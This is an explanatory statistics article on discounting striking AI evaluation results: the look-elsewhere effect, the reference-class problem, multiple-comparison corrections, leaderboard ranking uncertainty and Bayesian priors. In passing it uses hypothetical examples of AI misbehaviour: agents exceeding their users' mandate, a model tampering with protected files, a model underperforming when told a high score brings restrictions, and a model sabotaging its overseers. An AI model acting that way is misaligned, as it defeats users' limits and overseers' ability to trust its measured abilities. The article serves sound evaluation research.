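# Striking coincidences in AI evaluation results: the look-elsewhere effect, the reference-class problem and how to discount them

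## How searching many AI results produces striking coincidences

The look-elsewhere effect is the overstatement of evidence that occurs when someone picks out a result because it was the most striking of many. The name comes from particle physics, where a bump in the data at one mass is weaker evidence if physicists would have been just as excited by a bump at any of a hundred other masses. Statisticians study the same effect as multiple comparisons. A related puzzle in the philosophy of probability, the reference-class problem, is that the chance of an event depends on which group of similar events it is compared with, and there are usually several to choose from.

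Both matter for AI evaluation, the measurement of what AI models can do and how they behave. Evaluations are easy to run in bulk, and a single one can yield thousands of scores and transcripts. A person who reads through the output and reports the oddest thing has carried out a search, even if nobody thought of it as one. Some of the oddness then comes from the searching, and it is hard to work out how much.

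### What an evaluation produces

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the score is usually the percentage correct. Benchmarks vary widely in size. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paper on detecting drops in model quality, gives two examples from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score for ranking models. AIME25 has 30 competition mathematics problems, and in autumn 2025 the index used ten runs per model. MMLU Pro has over 12,000 questions, and the index used one run.

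Evaluators repeat runs because most models choose their words partly at random, so a model may get a problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 problems, its score on a single run will typically be about nine percentage points away from 50%. With 12,000 questions, the typical error is under half a point. Small benchmarks therefore often produce large gaps between equally good models.

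Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to provoke bad behaviour from a model. A second AI model, called a judge, now usually scores the transcripts, which record what the first model wrote and did. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, includes a typical automated run. An auditor model ran each of 106 scenarios three times with each target model, in conversations of up to 15 turns, which produced about 318 transcripts per target. A judge scored every transcript for how concerning it was and how bizarre the target's unprompted behaviour was, and the researchers kept the 50 with the highest combined scores.

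This is a sensible way to give an investigating agent some leads. But it would return the 50 most alarming of the 318 transcripts even if the model had nothing wrong with it. Someone who saw only those 50 would get a poor idea of the other 268.

Judges can also score the same transcript in several ways, and each added score is another chance to find something striking. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) examines whether AI agents go further than their users asked. One judge gives each transcript two ratings from 1 to 10, one for how far the agent exceeded its mandate and one for how serious the consequences were. Other judges work as trip-wires, each giving a yes or no on one specific behaviour, such as making a protected file writable.

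### Local and global p-values

To judge how surprising a result is, we have to assume that nothing unusual is going on and ask what would happen then. Statisticians call this assumption the null hypothesis. In a comparison of two models on a benchmark, the usual null hypothesis is that the models are equally good and the gap between their scores is luck.

The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A p-value of 0.001 means that luck alone would produce a gap at least this large once in a thousand comparisons. It does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 0.1% chance of being true, because that chance also depends on how plausible a real difference was to begin with.

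Suppose an evaluator compares every pair of 10 models on each of 30 benchmarks. Ten models make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so there are 45 × 30 = 1,350 comparisons. Suppose also that all ten models are equally good at everything. Each comparison still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching p = 0.001, so the evaluator should expect about 1.35 of them to do so. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that none does is 0.999^1350, or about 0.26, so the probability of at least one is 74% and the probability of two or more is 39%.

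An evaluator who finds such a gap and reports that one model beats another on one benchmark, with p = 0.001, is giving a local p-value, which is calculated as if the picked result were the only one examined. The global p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, that the whole search would produce a result at least as striking. Here it is 0.74. The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one, or about 740 in this case.

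The trial factor approaches the number of comparisons only when the local p-value is very small. If the best result had reached p = 0.00001, the global p-value would have been about 0.013 and the trial factor about 1,340. A search of this size can still produce convincing evidence, but the local result has to be much more extreme than the one in the example.

The 74% figure is idealised because it assumes the comparisons are independent, when in fact they share models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) illustrates the difference with four models, which make six pairs. At the common threshold of p = 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26% if the six tests were independent. In the paper's simulation it was about 19%, which is lower but still nearly one in five.

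Particle physicists have dealt with this problem for longer than AI researchers have. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes a 1968 survey in which the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that the field was generating at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance produces a bump of four standard deviations about once in 32,000 tries, so Rosenfeld expected several a year by chance alone.

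They also retell a story from Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture. A colleague had written a program, GAME, that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones drawn from a smooth curve with no particle in it. The first experimenter to try it picked out two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one. People are poor at judging by eye what chance can produce, and there is little reason to think that people reading AI transcripts do better.

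A real discovery can survive the correction. When the ATLAS experiment at CERN reported the Higgs boson in 2012, the local p-value was 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. Physicists had searched a wide range of masses because they did not know the particle's mass in advance. Correcting for that search multiplied the p-value by a trial factor of about 100, to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is still less than one in five million.

### One case, many classes

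So far the chance expectation has been nearly effortless to calculate, because assuming that two models are equally good determines how often each result would occur by luck. Red-teamers seldom have such a convenient assumption. If a model tampers with a protected file in a few transcripts, they have to estimate how often an unremarkable model would do the same, using some group of cases called the reference class.

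Choosing a reference class is an old problem. The logician John Venn observed in *The Logic of Chance* (second edition, 1876) that every individual thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. His example was the probability that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to both the class of fifty-year-old Englishmen and the class of people with consumption, whose members reach sixty-one at different rates. Hans Reichenbach named the problem in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) and recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

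That advice runs out when two narrow classes overlap and nobody has statistics for the overlap. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a case of this kind that philosophers call the Gatecrashers. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only 10 have paid. Ten of those present are former Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three are Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout, the only one there. The probability that Alfred sneaked in is 99% going by the whole crowd, 10% going by the scouts and about 33% going by the Canadians. (Taken literally, the figures give Alfred away. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers where there were only ten, so one person must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred, who therefore paid. A slightly larger number of payers would repair the example.)

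In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that the difficulty extends beyond the definition of probability as frequency within a class. Rival interpretations, Hájek argued, either face some form of the problem or avoid it by giving no guidance about what to believe. Hájek proposed treating conditional probability as the basic notion. On this view, there is one probability that Alfred has paid given that Alfred is a scout, and another given that Alfred is Canadian, but there is no unconditional probability behind them. This explains what the numbers mean but leaves open which of them to act on.

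Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about predictions made in bulk. If two statistical models disagree about a large number of people, those people form a reference class, and the data for that class will show that at least one model is wrong. An evaluator with thousands of scored transcripts can use this, but it helps much less with a single transcript that someone has selected. That is the same situation as Alfred's, and Roth and Tolbert do not claim to have solved it.

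### Two choices that look like one

The reference class supplies the chance expectation and so determines the local p-value. The family of comparisons, meaning all the comparisons that could have produced a result reported as equally striking, determines how far the global p-value lies above the local one. People easily confuse the two because the striking case belongs to both, and they tend to argue about both by saying that a result is "less surprising than it looks".

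An invented example separates the look-elsewhere effect from the reference-class problem. A model tampers with a protected file in 4 of 50 trials. Earlier models did this in 1% of trials across all coding tasks, but in 5% of trials where the instructions, as in this test, pressed the model to finish no matter what. The evaluator may have been watching for only this behaviour, or for twenty behaviours, any of which they would have reported. For simplicity, the twenty behaviours are independent and equally common.

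| Reference class | Expected rate | p-value if one behaviour was watched | p-value if twenty were watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coding tasks | 1% | 0.0016 | 0.03 |
| Tasks with pressure to finish | 5% | 0.24 | 0.996 |

The table's rows differ in reference class, and its columns differ in family. If the expected rate is low, the result remains somewhat surprising even after a search through twenty behaviours. If the expected rate is high, the result is unsurprising even before accounting for the search. Citing the low rate in ordinary coding tasks doesn't answer the objection that twenty behaviours were searched, and that objection doesn't account for the pressure in the instructions. How wide the family should be is also disputed.

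### Diaconis and Mosteller on coincidences

*Methods for Studying Coincidences* (1989), by the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller, is the classic study of the subject. Its main explanations for coincidences without an obvious cause are the large number of opportunities for them to occur, the counting of near matches as matches, how memory and perception work, and causes that nobody has noticed yet.

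They proposed a "law of truly large numbers", which holds that with a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen. Singal (2004) quotes their arithmetic in *Coincidences*. If something happens to one person in a million each day, then in a country of 250 million people it will happen 250 times a day and close to 100,000 times a year.

Their best illustration is a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice in four months. The *New York Times* put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion, which is correct for a person who buys one ticket in each of exactly two lotteries and wins both. Applying that figure to her win is wrong in both of the ways just described. She had bought many tickets, so a person with two tickets was the wrong reference class. Nobody had named her beforehand either, and a double win by anyone in the United States would have made the same headline, so the family included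 every regular player in the country. Stephen Samuels and George McCabe of Purdue University calculated that the chance of a double winner somewhere in the country was better than even over seven years and better than 1 in 30 over four months.

Counting near matches enlarges the search, but this is harder to notice because it adds no data. Diaconis and Mosteller used birthdays to show the effect. MathWorld's *Birthday Problem* solves the ordinary version by multiplying the chances that each person has a different birthday from everyone before, which are 364/365 for the second person, 363/365 for the third, and so on. For 23 people the product is just below one half, so the chance that at least two share a birthday is 50.7%. So few people are enough because they form 253 pairs, each with a 1 in 365 chance of a match. The same kind of calculation applies to 1,350 comparisons with a 1 in 1,000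 chance each.

If birthdays on neighbouring days also count as a match, 14 people are enough for a 54% chance of one, and the chance among the original 23 rises to 89% (DasGupta, 2005, *The matching, birthday and the strong birthday problem*). *Birthday Surprises* (2005), a reposted column by the mathematics writer Ivars Peterson, gives figures for wider windows. Among seven people, there is about a 60% chance that two have birthdays within a week of each other, and among four people, there is about a 70% chance that two have birthdays within 30 days.

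Diaconis and Mosteller's approximation shows where this comes from. With d days in the year, and matches allowed up to k days apart, the group needed for an even chance is about

n ≈ 1.2 × √(d / (2k + 1)).

The term 2k + 1 is the number of days that count as a hit for any one person. That is one day if the match must be exact, three if a neighbouring day also counts, and fifteen if any day within a week counts.

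The same thing happens to the 1,350 comparisons if the evaluator would have been equally willing to report a gap in refusal rates or answer length. Three measures make 4,050 comparisons, and if these are independent, the chance of at least one result at p = 0.001 rises from 74% to 98%. Relaxing the threshold to p = 0.003 on the original measure has practically the same effect. The evaluator may do either without noticing, because the measure that showed a gap tends to look like the obvious choice afterwards. *Continuation audits* includes a partial safeguard. Its trip-wire judges mark a verdict as a tough call when the agent's action is close to the limit of what the user allowed, so the researchers can separate near matches from clear ones before comparing models.

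Selective memory is also a form of search. As Singal summarises the point, people remember notable events and forget ordinary ones, so coincidences seem more common than they are. Ranking transcripts by how alarming they look has the same effect in an automated audit, but the ordinary transcripts are still saved, so anyone can go back and count them.

Sometimes a coincidence has a hidden cause and is a sign of something real. The birthday problem gives a small example. The usual calculation assumes that all days are equally likely, and any departure from that makes matches more common. Actual birthdays are too evenly spread to change the result noticeably. In Peterson's American figures, monthly birth rates run from about 5% below average in January to about 7% above it in September. Heavy clumping would make a large difference. DasGupta describes a version in which the popularity of each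 day is unknown and every possible pattern of popularity is equally likely. In that version, a group needs only 17 people, instead of 23, for an even chance of a match.

Clumping in AI results can have mundane or interesting causes. Two models may give the same bizarre wrong answer because they learned from the same web page or because the answer key contains an error. A model may score far below the others on a single mathematics benchmark because the scoring script cannot read its formatting. A very small global p-value would rightly rule out luck in all these cases, but it would not show that the models share a hidden goal or that one is worse at mathematics.

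There are four main views on how to discount a striking result once the search behind it is known. One is to count the comparisons and require stronger evidence the more there were. Another is to base the discount on how plausible the finding was beforehand, and to shrink extreme estimates towards the average of their group. A third is to treat the result only as a lead and test the pattern again on data that weren't used to find it. The fourth is that some claims need no discount. If the claim is only that a model can do a certain thing, one genuine transcript of the model doing it is enough, however many transcripts somebody had to read to find it.

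## The first view: count every comparison and correct for it

On the first view, anyone who reports a striking result should correct it for every comparison they made in finding it, including those they don't report. Particle physicists have long done this, and some recent statistical tools for AI evaluation do it automatically.

### Why the correction isn't a penalty

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Binary Hypothesis Testing* that the correction repairs a mismatched comparison, and that the common description of it as a tax on broad searches misses this. If an experimenter scans a spectrum and picks the tallest peak, the fair comparison is with the tallest peaks in spectra that contain no signal. A local p-value instead compares that peak with the heights at one fixed place in those spectra. An experimenter who scans simulated null data in the same way as the real data needs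 no further correction.

Their worked example is a simulated spectrum with one weak emission line. The local p-value at the tallest peak is a little under 0.005. They scanned 5,000 simulated spectra with no line, and 7.7% of these had a peak at least as tall somewhere. The global p-value is therefore 0.077, about 16 times the local one.

The same argument applies to the evaluator who ran 1,350 comparisons and reported the best. That result should be compared with the best of 1,350 under the null hypothesis. Grosso and colleagues describe a general way to do this, which is to shuffle the labels on the data and repeat the whole analysis. An evaluator would randomly reassign each question's answers among the models, so that the models' names no longer meant anything, then rerun the full search and note the smallest p-value. A few thousand repeats would show how often chance alone produces a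 p-value as small as the real one. Physicists do the equivalent with simulated collisions. The CDF experiment near Chicago searched 5,036 mass distributions for bumps, and its physicists judged the best bump by running the same search on simulated data with no new particle in it.

Unreported comparisons have to count too, because leaving them out makes a result look better without changing the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of the Chatbot Arena ranking, found that one provider had privately tested 27 variants before publishing a single model, which took second place. If all 27 were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would on average score about two standard errors above its true level. Readers who see only the published model cannot calculate this inflation. Chandrahas (2026) guards against a milder version of the problem in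 *evalci*, a software library for comparing models, by correcting for every pair of models in the results table, even if the user wants to report only a few.

The first view also doesn't depend on how plausible anyone thought a finding was beforehand. A sceptic and an enthusiast who agree on the list of comparisons will calculate the same correction.

### Controlling the chance of any false positive

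The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a family of comparisons. To keep this rate at or below α, usually 0.05, across m comparisons, the Bonferroni correction counts a comparison as significant only if its p-value is at most α/m. If the null hypothesis is true for a comparison, the chance that it passes this threshold is at most α/m. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their individual chances, so the chance of any false positive is at most m × α/m = α. With 1,350 comparisons and α = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.000037. Multiplying each p-value by m and comparing the result with α is equivalent.

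Nothing in this argument requires the comparisons to be independent, although the threshold is stricter than necessary when they are strongly correlated. If they are independent, an exact threshold is available. The chance that m independent comparisons with true null hypotheses all stay above a threshold t is (1 − t)^m. Setting this equal to 1 − α gives the Šidák correction:

t = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m)

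For ten comparisons at 0.05, the Šidák threshold is 0.00512 and Bonferroni's is 0.005, so the choice between them makes little difference. The same reasoning gives a global p-value of 1 − (1 − p)^m, the formula behind the 74% for the ten equally good models.

In 1979 the statistician Sture Holm improved on Bonferroni's correction without adding assumptions. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2) and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The results before that one are significant.

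Although Holm's thresholds loosen at each step, the chance of any false positive is still at most α. Suppose that m₀ of the null hypotheses are true, and consider the first of these that Holm's method rejects. Every earlier rejection was of one of the m − m₀ real effects, so at least m₀ comparisons remained at that step and the threshold was at most α/m₀. By Bonferroni's argument, the chance that any of the m₀ true null hypotheses produces a p-value that small is at most α.

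*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* simulated four equally good models. Uncorrected tests produced a false positive 19% of the time, and the Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%.

### Controlling the share of false positives

An evaluator who is drawing up a list of things to investigate may not mind if a few entries turn out to be luck. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. (If there are no such results, the share counts as zero.)

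Suppose the evaluator accepts every result with a p-value of at most t, and k results qualify. Luck alone would put at most about m × t of the m results below t, so false positives should make up at most about m × t / k of the accepted results. Keeping this share at or below α requires t ≤ kα/m. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure therefore sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and accepts the first k. The guarantee holds exactly for independent comparisons, and it also holds under some forms of correlation.

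Suppose ten comparisons gave the p-values in the table, and the evaluator sets α at 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
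| 7 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni and Šidák each keep two results. Holm also keeps two, because the third p-value is above 0.0063 and the procedure stops there. (A third p-value of 0.006 would have passed Holm and failed Bonferroni.) Benjamini-Hochberg keeps six, the same six that pass with no correction. In a list of six, we would expect about 10 × 0.028 = 0.28 false positives by chance, or just under 5% of the list. Adding the seventh result would raise the estimate to 2 in 7.

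The sixth result passes only because five others are strong. If the other nine p-values had been unremarkable, 0.028 would have had to meet a threshold of 0.005. The guarantee covers the whole list, not a single result that someone later picks because it makes a good headline.

### Which error rate to control

Whether to control the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate depends on what the evaluator will do with the results. Grosso and colleagues recommend the false discovery rate for screening, where each false lead wastes only the effort of a follow-up, and the family-wise error rate for a claim of discovery. If one of 20 results declared significant is false, the share of false positives is a tolerable 5%, but the evaluator has still made the kind of mistake that controlling the family-wise error rate is meant to prevent.

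A red team that tests 200 behaviours to decide which ones are worth a week's work is screening. A safety report that says a model sabotages its overseers rests on one finding, so it needs the stricter standard. An evaluator can use both standards by screening first and then retesting the behaviours that pass. For physics, Grosso and colleagues suggest flagging any result that reaches three standard deviations after correction, and requiring five on a fresh dataset before claiming a discovery.

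Claims that something is absent need separate thought. Physicists don't correct for the search when they rule out a particle at a given mass. Grosso and colleagues support this by citing the statistician Richard Lockhart's proof that the trial factor is never more than the number of null hypotheses that could all be true together. When physicists rule out masses, each null hypothesis is that the particle has one particular mass. Only one of these can be true, so no correction is needed.

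The exemption doesn't apply to most safety evaluations. Suppose a team checks whether each of twenty bad behaviours is rarer than 1%, using a test that wrongly clears a behaviour at most 5% of the time. A model could easily show all twenty at rates of 1% or more, so all twenty null hypotheses could be true. If every behaviour occurred at exactly 1% and the tests were independent, the team would wrongly clear at least one of them 64% of the time.

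### Scanning a continuous range

Bonferroni works poorly for a search along a continuous range, such as a range of possible particle masses, because the number of comparisons depends on how many points the physicist chooses to check. Doubling the number of points doubles the correction, but neighbouring points use nearly the same data, so the extra points add little to the chance of a fluke. In one of Grosso and colleagues' examples, a scan of 350 closely spaced points has a true trial factor of about 50.

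Physicists could find the trial factor by simulation alone, but confirming a result of five standard deviations takes around ten million simulated datasets. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, found a way to estimate the factor with about a hundred.

1. At each mass, calculate how much better the data fit with a particle at that mass than without one. The resulting number, q, is the square of the local significance in standard deviations, so a result of four standard deviations has q = 16.
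2. Simulate about a hundred datasets under the null hypothesis and plot q against mass for each of them. The plot is a wiggly line that rises wherever chance produces something like a signal.
3. Pick a low level, such as q = 0.5, and count how often the line crosses it going upwards. In their example the average was 4.34 crossings per dataset.
4. Extrapolate to the level of the real result. A theorem by the statistician R. B. Davies gives the rate at which crossings become rarer at higher levels, which here is e^(−(c − 0.5)/2) for a level c. From 0.5 to 16 this is a factor of about 2,300, so a null dataset has on average about 0.0019 upward crossings of q = 16.
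5. Add the local p-value, to allow for a line that is already above the level where the range begins. The total is an upper limit on the global p-value, and for rare results it is nearly exact.

Almost every simulated dataset crosses the low level several times, so a small number of datasets is enough to estimate the average number of crossings precisely. Gross and Vitells checked the extrapolation against about a million simulated datasets and found excellent agreement for large values of q.

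They also express the result as an effective number of independent search regions, 5.58 in their example. For a strong result with a local significance of Z standard deviations, the trial factor is approximately

1 + √(π/2) × 5.58 × Z.

At four standard deviations this comes to 1 + 1.253 × 5.58 × 4, or about 29. Using the crossing count directly gives about 30.5. Gross and Vitells count dips as well as bumps, so the local p-value is about 0.00006 and the global one is about 0.0018.

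Fewer than six regions produce a trial factor of 29 because the physicist searches twice, first by choosing the best region and then by adjusting the mass within it to get the best fit. The second step helps more when the peak is higher, so the trial factor grows with the significance. At five standard deviations it would be about 36.

The ATLAS search for the Higgs boson covered masses from 110 to 600 GeV. Correcting for its trial factor of about 100 lowered the significance only from 5.9 to 5.1 standard deviations, because at this level a hundredfold change in the p-value shifts the significance by less than one standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues report that the CMS result fell from 5.0 to 4.6. Physicists conventionally apply their five-standard-deviation threshold before the correction, which leaves a margin for all the other searches that nobody can count. Grosso and colleagues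 propose applying it after the correction. Under that rule, ATLAS would still have passed, but CMS would have needed more data.

Some AI searches resemble these scans. An evaluator might slide a cut-off along a continuous score until the gap between two models is widest, or search a year of logs for the date when a model's behaviour changed. A developer might search closely spaced checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) for the moment a behaviour appeared. Adjacent cut-offs or dates share most of their data, and adjacent checkpoints share most of their training. The trial factor also depends on the width of the feature. Searching a year of logs for changes that last a day gives about seven times as many chances as searching for changes that last a week.

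Other searches cover discrete options with no natural order, such as models, benchmarks, prompts and types of behaviour. The ordinary corrections suit both these searches and scans with only a few widely spaced points. For example, a judge that rates transcripts in whole numbers from 1 to 10 allows only nine cut-offs, so multiplying the p-value by nine is simple and safe. When the points are too far apart to influence one another, the Gross-Vitells method can overstate the correction by a factor of about two.

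### What the corrections do to leaderboards

Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. Chandrahas tested all 36 using published scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and scored between 69.4% and 89.9%. After Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These were the gaps between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo (1.3 points), Nemotron-4 340B and Llama 3 70B (1.0 points), and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.8 points).

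All three had a corrected p-value of 0.065. The other 33 pairs had already passed, so Holm's method multiplied the smallest of the remaining three p-values by only 3. That p-value was therefore about 0.022 before the correction, and at least one of these gaps would have counted as significant without it. A more powerful test that matched the models' answers question by question might have resolved some of the three, but Chandrahas could not run one because only the overall scores were public.

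*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison* did have matched answers from six small models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. Under another, equally defensible statistical model, one of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, just missing the 0.0033 threshold. A result this close to the threshold should not carry much weight under either statistical model.

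Pairwise tests can also give each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, used such ranges to study MMLU and found that rankings varied substantially between subjects. A secure place in the overall ranking may therefore be a poor guide to a model's rank in law or chemistry. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) includes rank ranges based on Holm's method in its experiments, which use the results of 395 models on six benchmarks. There are 77,815 pairs among 395 models, so the strictest of Holm's thresholds would be about 0.0000006.

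Most people use a leaderboard to see which model is best, but the winner is also a result picked from many. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (ICML 2026) used simulations calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard to estimate how often the reported winner would really be the best model, and found that it was between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. The paper proposes replacing the single winner with a set of plausible winners, chosen so that it includes the true best model at least 95% of the time. To build the set, the method repeatedly resamples the questions, keeping all the models' answers to each question together, and estimates how much the gaps between models could vary by chance. The sets contained between 8 and 35 models.

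A figure of 0% sounds worse than it is, because the reported winner may be only a fraction of a point behind the true best model. In that case, someone who chooses the reported winner loses almost nothing, but the claim that one laboratory has overtaken another has much weaker support.

### The objection that correction hides real effects

Stricter thresholds miss more real effects. The emission line in Zhang and colleagues' example was real, but the correction raised its p-value from under 0.005 to 0.077. In a safety evaluation, a missed effect might be a dangerous behaviour that nobody follows up.

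Part of the reply is that an evaluator who fears missing real effects should control the false discovery rate. Grosso and colleagues simulated a search through 50 classes of particle collision, 10 of which contained a real signal. Without any correction, 85% of searches flagged at least one empty class, and one in five of the flagged classes was empty. With the Bonferroni correction, searches found 3.4 of the 10 signals on average. With Benjamini-Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate, they found 4.9, and about 4% of the flagged classes were empty. They still missed about half the signals. Those they missed were weak, and finding more of them at the same error rate would have taken more data.

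Correcting for many comparisons takes less extra data than people tend to expect. The sample needed to detect a given gap is proportional to (z₁ + z₂)², where z₁ is the number of standard deviations a result needs to pass the threshold, and z₂ is 0.84 if the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For a single comparison at 0.05, z₁ is 1.96, and Bonferroni raises it to 3.23 for 40 comparisons. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated that correcting for 40 comparisons multiplies the required sample by 2.11. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

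| Comparisons | Standard deviations needed | Sample needed, relative to one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 40 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 1,350 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

Testing a million comparisons and correcting for all of them takes only about five times as much data as testing one. This is probably the best answer to the objection, because researchers can then search broadly and correct for every comparison wherever data are easy to collect.

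Kotawala applied the calculation to five models on four benchmarks, which gave 40 comparisons. Before correction, 11 of the 40 gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably, and after correction 14 were. Those 11 included all seven gaps of two percentage points or less, so the three that the correction added were larger. With Benjamini-Hochberg, no gap of more than five points lost significance.

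Better tests can also offset the increase in sample size that the correction requires. When two models answer the same questions, comparing their answers question by question removes much of the noise caused by differences in question difficulty. On the same 40 comparisons, Kotawala found that this typically reduced the required sample by a factor of 2.15, almost exactly the factor by which the correction had increased it. An evaluator who has been treating the two sets of answers as unrelated could therefore switch to a matched test and apply the correction with practically no increase in the required sample.

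Checking results repeatedly as they arrive also requires more data. Kotawala also tried a test that stays valid however often someone looks, which is useful for a leaderboard that changes every week. On a 12,032-question benchmark, it needed 2.15 times as much data as a test done once, which matches the previous figure only by coincidence. One gap between neighbouring models had an ordinary p-value of 0.00006 and still failed this test.

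More data isn't always available. If a competition exam has 30 problems, running a model on it a hundred times reduces only the noise from the model's own randomness. The extra runs don't show how the model would do on other problems the exam could have included.

Larger samples also don't address the complaint that counting treats every comparison alike, whether it tests something researchers expected or something close to absurd. An evaluator who takes the first view can partly allow for this, because Bonferroni's argument works for any set of thresholds that add up to α. If α is 0.05, they could reserve 0.04 for the one comparison that theory predicts and divide the remaining 0.01 among the rest, provided they decide this before looking at the data. But the method doesn't specify how large the favoured share should be.

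## The second view: let prior odds and shrinkage set the discount

An evaluator who reserves most of α for the one comparison that theory predicts is already using prior plausibility. Bayesian statisticians hold the second view, that plausibility should set the whole discount. The evaluator writes down how likely each kind of effect was before seeing the data and how the data would look in each case. The rules of probability then determine how much to believe, with no separate penalty for having searched.

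### Prior odds and the Bayes factor

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' theorem describes how data should change them:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before seeing the data, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing them. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the claim is true, divided by their probability under the null hypothesis.

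Suppose an evaluator finds that a model scores lower when told in its instructions that a high score will lead to restrictions, and also scores lower on questions with a prime number of letters. Each result has a Bayes factor of 100. If the prior odds of the first claim were 1 to 10, they are now 10 to 1 in its favour. But if the second claim started at 1 to 100,000, its odds have risen only to 1 to 1,000, and the evaluator should still attribute the second result to chance.

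The prior odds can account for the size of the search. If the evaluator with 1,350 comparisons thinks there is an even chance that exactly one of the gaps is real, with no idea which, each gap has a prior probability of 1 in 2,700. A Bayes factor of 100 raises that to only about 4%. Doubling the number of comparisons would halve each prior probability, which is practically the Bonferroni correction. But if the evaluator thinks each gap independently has a one-in-ten chance of being real, the same Bayes factor gives a probability of 92%, however many other comparisons there are. On the second view, then, a wider search calls for a bigger discount only if it lowers the prior probability of each gap.

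### When a coincidence becomes evidence

In *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, the psychologists Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007) use this arithmetic to define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the accepted explanation, but not strongly enough to overcome the alternative's low prior odds. With higher prior odds or a larger Bayes factor, the same event would count as evidence of a hidden cause.

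An improbable result strikes people as a coincidence when they can think of an explanation that would make it likely. On 11 September 2002, a year after the attacks on New York, a state lottery draw produced the digits 9-1-1. The chance of this was 1 in 1,000, but so was the chance of 4-7-2, which nobody would have remarked on. Griffiths and Tenenbaum cite a psychologist who offered an explanation for 9-1-1, telling a newspaper that the shared thoughts of New Yorkers might have caused it. If thoughts could do this without fail, the Bayes factor would be 1,000, and someone who had given the theory odds of one in a billion should now give it one in a million.

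Their two main examples come from London. In 1854 the physician John Snow found that cholera deaths in Soho clustered tightly around one water pump. Snow had already begun to argue that bad air did not spread the disease, and he suspected the pump, so the prior odds were reasonable and the cluster added strong evidence. During the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were falling in clusters. R. D. Clarke of the Prudential Assurance Company later divided 144 square miles of south London into small squares, counted where 537 bombs had landed and found that the counts varied as they would if the bombs had fallen at random. The pattern was no more likely under deliberate aim than under chance, so there was no evidence of aim for the prior odds to discount.

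Even a few observations can be convincing when a good theory explains them. In *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories*, Griffiths (2004) describes how Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar paths about 76 years apart. Three observations are too few for a significance test. But Newton's physics allowed for a single comet on an elliptical orbit, and Halley's prediction that it would return in 1758 was correct.

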